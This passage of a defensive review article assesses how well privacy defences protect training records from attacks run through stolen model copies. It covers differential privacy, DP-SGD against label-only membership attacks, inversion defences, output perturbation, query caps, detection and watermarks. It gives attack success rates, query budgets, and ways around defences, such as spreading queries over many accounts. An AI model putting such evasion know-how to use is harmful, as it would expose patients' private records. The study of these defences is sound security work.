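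| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | practically all |

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for developers, calls the guarantee strong for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak to non-existent above that. The table gives little support for the middle category, because the formula permits an almost perfect attack at $\varepsilon = 10$. The guide describes 10 as a widely used but undocumented goal. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) applies the same categories to synthetic data and calls the guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own. If a hospital generated a synthetic table with a small $\varepsilon$, the guarantee would also cover any local model an attacker trained on that table.

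The definition protects a single record, but a patient may have several. If Alice has five radiographs in the training set and the hospital trains with $\varepsilon = 1$, her overall protection is only $\varepsilon = 5$. Retraining also weakens the guarantee. If an attacker copies two versions of the model, each trained on her record with $\varepsilon = 1$, the combined guarantee is only $\varepsilon = 2$. The guarantee also does not stop a copy from revealing what the target learned about the population, such as a correlation between ethnicity and surgical procedures.

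### Private training at an epsilon of 20

Oksuz and colleagues tested whether training defences protect against LoMime, their label-only membership attack that works through a copy of the target model. They retrained the Location target with DP-SGD, with dropout and with L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights), then stole each version. The table gives some of their settings, including the strongest for each defence.

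| Training of the target | Target's test accuracy | Copy's fidelity to this target | AUC on the target | AUC on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.8% | 0.913 | 0.892 | 0.896 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 20$ | 60.0% | 0.854 | 0.764 | 0.735 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 61.2% | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.792 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 200$ | 60.9% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.831 |
| Dropout, 80% | 61.3% | 0.927 | 0.850 | 0.842 |
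| L2 regularisation, strongest | 66.6% | 0.916 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

The target's defences also protected the copy. The attack did not do noticeably better on the copy than on the target in any of the defended versions. Compared with the undefended copy, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 20$ reduced the attack's AUC advantage over guessing by about 41%, L2 regularisation by 17% and dropout by 14%.

The result at $\varepsilon = 20$ is an empirical finding about one attack. The formal guarantee does not explain it, because at that value the guarantee allows an attack that is almost always right. Clipping the gradients and adding noise make it harder for a network to memorise single records, and *How to DP-fy ML* notes that memorisation can fall substantially even when $\varepsilon$ is large. A stronger attack, such as one that imitates the whole process with shadow copies, might still recover more.

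Small differences in the table mean little. The AUC on the target was lower at $\varepsilon = 200$ than at 100, even though a larger $\varepsilon$ allows more leakage. Every attack accuracy that Oksuz and colleagues report for these tests is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests they tested the attacks on only 300 records. With so few records, chance can shift an accuracy by two or three percentage points.

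They also say that DP-SGD made the model notably less useful, but at $\varepsilon = 20$ the target's test accuracy fell by less than one point. Its agreement with the undefended model fell sharply, to 66%, but a customer has no reason to care about that. L2 regularisation raised test accuracy by almost six points, so the hospital would want it for a model this overfitted even if nobody were attacking.

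### Does private training make a model harder to steal?

Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, separately tested whether the noise hinders model stealing, using a small network that sorts sensor recordings into two classes. Their attacker has taken over a device in the field, sends its recordings and slightly altered versions of them to the target, and sees only the predicted labels. In the experiments, these recordings came from the test set.

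When Trieu and colleagues increased the noise in training from its lowest to its highest setting, the target's accuracy fell from about 72% to about 60%. They measured the attacker's difficulty by how far the copy's accuracy lagged behind the target's. When the attacker had 30% of the test set, the copy lagged by 9.7 points at the lowest noise, 5.2 at a middle setting and 2.4 at the highest. The gap therefore narrowed as the noise grew, mostly because the target got worse, although Trieu and colleagues conclude that noise dampens stealing. Their measure also doesn't show whether the copy gives the same answers as the target, since two models can be equally accurate and disagree on many inputs. The LoMime tests did measure this agreement, called fidelity, and DP-SGD lowered it from 91% to about 85%.

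They ran no privacy attack on the copy. With a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the proof would cover even a perfect copy, but their $\delta$ is too large. They set it to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training records. A service that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with that $\delta$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

Trieu and colleagues also examined methods for computing on encrypted data. These methods hide a customer's input, and in some designs the model's parameters, from the machines that do the calculation. They do not protect the training records from attacks that use a copy of the model, because the customer gets the same answers as without encryption and can train a copy on them.

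### Defences against inversion

Several defences change training to make faces harder to reconstruct. BiDO makes the network's internal features depend less on the input and more on the label. MID limits how much information the prediction carries about the input, and adds random noise when the model makes a prediction. Neither has a guarantee like differential privacy's, so only experiments can show whether the protection extends to a copy.

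Nguyen and colleagues ran LOKT, which inverts copies trained on the target's labels, against both. The undefended network in the table is their VGG16. They do not name the baseline for BiDO, but the fall in white-box success they report matches the fall from this network to within a tenth of a point.

| Attack | No defence | BiDO | MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on the target | 97.0% | 87.5% | not reported |
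| Same attack on LOKT's copies | 87.3% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Direct label-only attack | 57.4% | 37.4% | 39.2% |

BiDO lowered the success rate of the white-box attack by about 9 points and that of the attack on the copies by about 27. Even so, LOKT succeeded for three people in five and remained much more successful than the direct attack.

SMILE, which uses a rough copy to find a starting face and then searches on the target, did much worse. Li and colleagues tested it on two networks trained on VGGFace2, against four defences: BiDO, MID, label smoothing with a negative factor (which changes the training labels), and transfer learning (which limits how many layers learn from the private photographs). The table shows the attack's success with the CelebA generator.

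| Defence | Network | PPA, white-box | SMILE | Better of two direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDO | MobileNetV2 | 94% | 22% | 12% |
| BiDO | Swin Transformer | 55% | 22% | 8% |
| MID | MobileNetV2 | 94% | 14% | 8% |
| MID | Swin Transformer | 84% | 6% | 18% |
| Label smoothing | MobileNetV2 | 88% | 31% | 8% |
| Label smoothing | Swin Transformer | 65% | 24% | 10% |
| Transfer learning | MobileNetV2 | 82% | 20% | 14% |
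| Transfer learning | Swin Transformer | 35% | 10% | 4% |

Li and colleagues did not attack undefended versions of these two networks, so the table cannot show exactly how much each defence helped. On their undefended VGGFace2 targets, with the same generator, SMILE reached 39% to 50% and PPA 94% to 100%. By that rough comparison, BiDO on MobileNetV2 barely reduced the white-box attack's success but halved SMILE's. It also lowered the network's own accuracy by 2.3 points.

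In the MID tests, noise in the target's answers disrupted SMILE's final search, so Li and colleagues left that step out. The figures of 14% and 6% in those rows therefore come from the copy alone. With the FFHQ generator, the copy of MobileNetV2 gave 29%, compared with 100% for the white-box attack and 41% for the better direct attack, so an attacker without white-box access would have done better here by attacking the target directly.

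BiDO may well protect a hospital that keeps its parameters secret, but testing it only against PPA on MobileNetV2 would have made it look useless. White-box tests are still the safer basis for a decision, because parameters can leak and black-box attacks improve. But they can also overstate a defence's strength. If a defence works by making the target's gradients useless, as rounding to 8-bit integers did for the palm recognisers, a white-box attack on the target fails, but an attack on a copy may still succeed because the copy's gradients are intact. Testing a defence properly therefore means attacking the target using its parameters, attacking it directly through queries, and attacking a copy.

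### Changing the answers

A hospital that does not want to retrain its model can change what the model returns. In their study of stolen BERT classifiers, He and colleagues returned only labels, added random noise to the probabilities, or used Reverse Sigmoid, which flattens the probabilities and disturbs all but the highest. They also tried Nasty Teacher, which instead trains the target so that its probabilities would mislead a copy. Their own method, Most Least, gives the most likely class a probability just above one half, the least likely class just under one half, and the rest zero. The results below are for the news classifier, where the attack infers which people an article names.

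| Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Attack on the copy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 72.0% | 84.2% |
| Labels only | 80.0% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Strongest noise | 65.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 80.0% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Nasty Teacher | 79.9% | 71.3% | 83.0% |
| Most Least | 80.0% | 48.0% | 82.1% |

Strong noise made the hospital's model less accurate than the stolen copy, because training on many noisy answers averages out much of the noise. The Most Least defence did degrade the copy, but only because He and colleagues trained it directly on the altered probabilities. An attacker who noticed the pattern could keep only the top class as a label and get a copy about as good as the one trained on labels alone.

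None of the defences did much against the attribute attack, and two of those in the table made it stronger. This result is weaker evidence against output defences than it seems, because much of the attack's success probably came from BERT and the attacker's own labelled texts, which changes to the target's answers cannot affect.

The membership results are a better guide to what hiding the probabilities achieves. A copy cannot recover information that the original model's answers leave out, so in that sense the protection extends to the copy. But labels on many inputs can together reveal what a single label hides, and LoMime succeeded using only labels. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, distilling with nearly bare labels reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Rounded probabilities contain more information than labels, so rounding should help less. Rounding and returning only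 labels both mainly increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

Hospitals can also refuse to explain their predictions. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that explanations of what would have reversed a decision, which make linear models easier to steal, also strengthen membership attacks based on shadow models. Withholding them therefore helps defend against both model stealing and membership attacks.

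Some defences protect only the record being queried. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes MIAShield, in which the owner trains several models and, for each query, leaves out those trained on the queried record. Models trained on Alice's radiograph therefore don't answer queries that contain it, but they still help to answer queries about other people's radiographs, and a copy trained on those answers can pick up traces of her record. No published work seems to have tested this, but it follows from how membership information passes through answers about other inputs. An owner who relied on such a method would see direct attacks fail and might wrongly conclude that the training set was safe.

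### Limiting and detecting queries

A limit on queries protects the records only until the attacker has a good enough copy. How many queries that takes varies enormously:

| Attack through a copy | Queries |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, equation solving | 113 at most |
| SMILE, one face | 3,500 |
| LoMime, Location | 100,000 |
| LoMime, Purchase or Texas | 1,000,000 |
| LOKT, 1,000-person recogniser | 12.66 million |

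A cap of 1,000 queries would have limited LoMime on Location to an AUC of 0.590. But it would not stop anyone from copying a simple linear model, or from testing 1,000 people with an attack that needs one query per person. A low cap also inconveniences honest customers, since a busy radiology department may send more than 1,000 images a week.

A limit on queries per account does little to stop attackers who use many accounts, unless the model's owner can tell which accounts belong together. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used 24,000 accounts and averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account. A million LoMime queries over the same number of accounts would come to about 42 each.

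Detection systems flag suspicious patterns in queries instead of counting them. Direct attacks are relatively easy to spot because the attacker sends many slight variations of one record, or many faces that come to resemble one person. Queries used to build a copy need not focus on any one person. LoMime's randomly altered records may look odd, but they do not reveal whom the attacker will later test.

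Detection can still help if it works early. If a hospital could match the 90 to 99 percent reduction that Anthropic cites for its own countermeasures, an attacker using LoMime on Purchase would get 100,000 or 10,000 answers instead of a million, and the AUC on the copy would fall from 0.865 to 0.715 or 0.566, respectively. A language-model company's figure may not apply to a hospital's classifier, because the hospital has far less traffic to learn from and probably no security team monitoring it.

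### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen model. The owner changes a small share of the answers according to a secret pattern, for example by preferring certain synonyms in generated text. A copy trained on those answers learns the pattern, and the owner can query the suspected copy to look for it. He et al. cite such methods among the defences against model stealing but do not test any.

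Watermarks suit a company that fears a competitor, because a competitor has to put the stolen model on the market to profit from it. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice was a patient can keep the copy on a private computer, where the hospital can't query it. The watermark also leaves the rest of each answer unchanged, including anything it reveals about Alice. If the copy does surface, the hospital may be able to prove the theft in court, but by then the attacker could have tested every name on the list.
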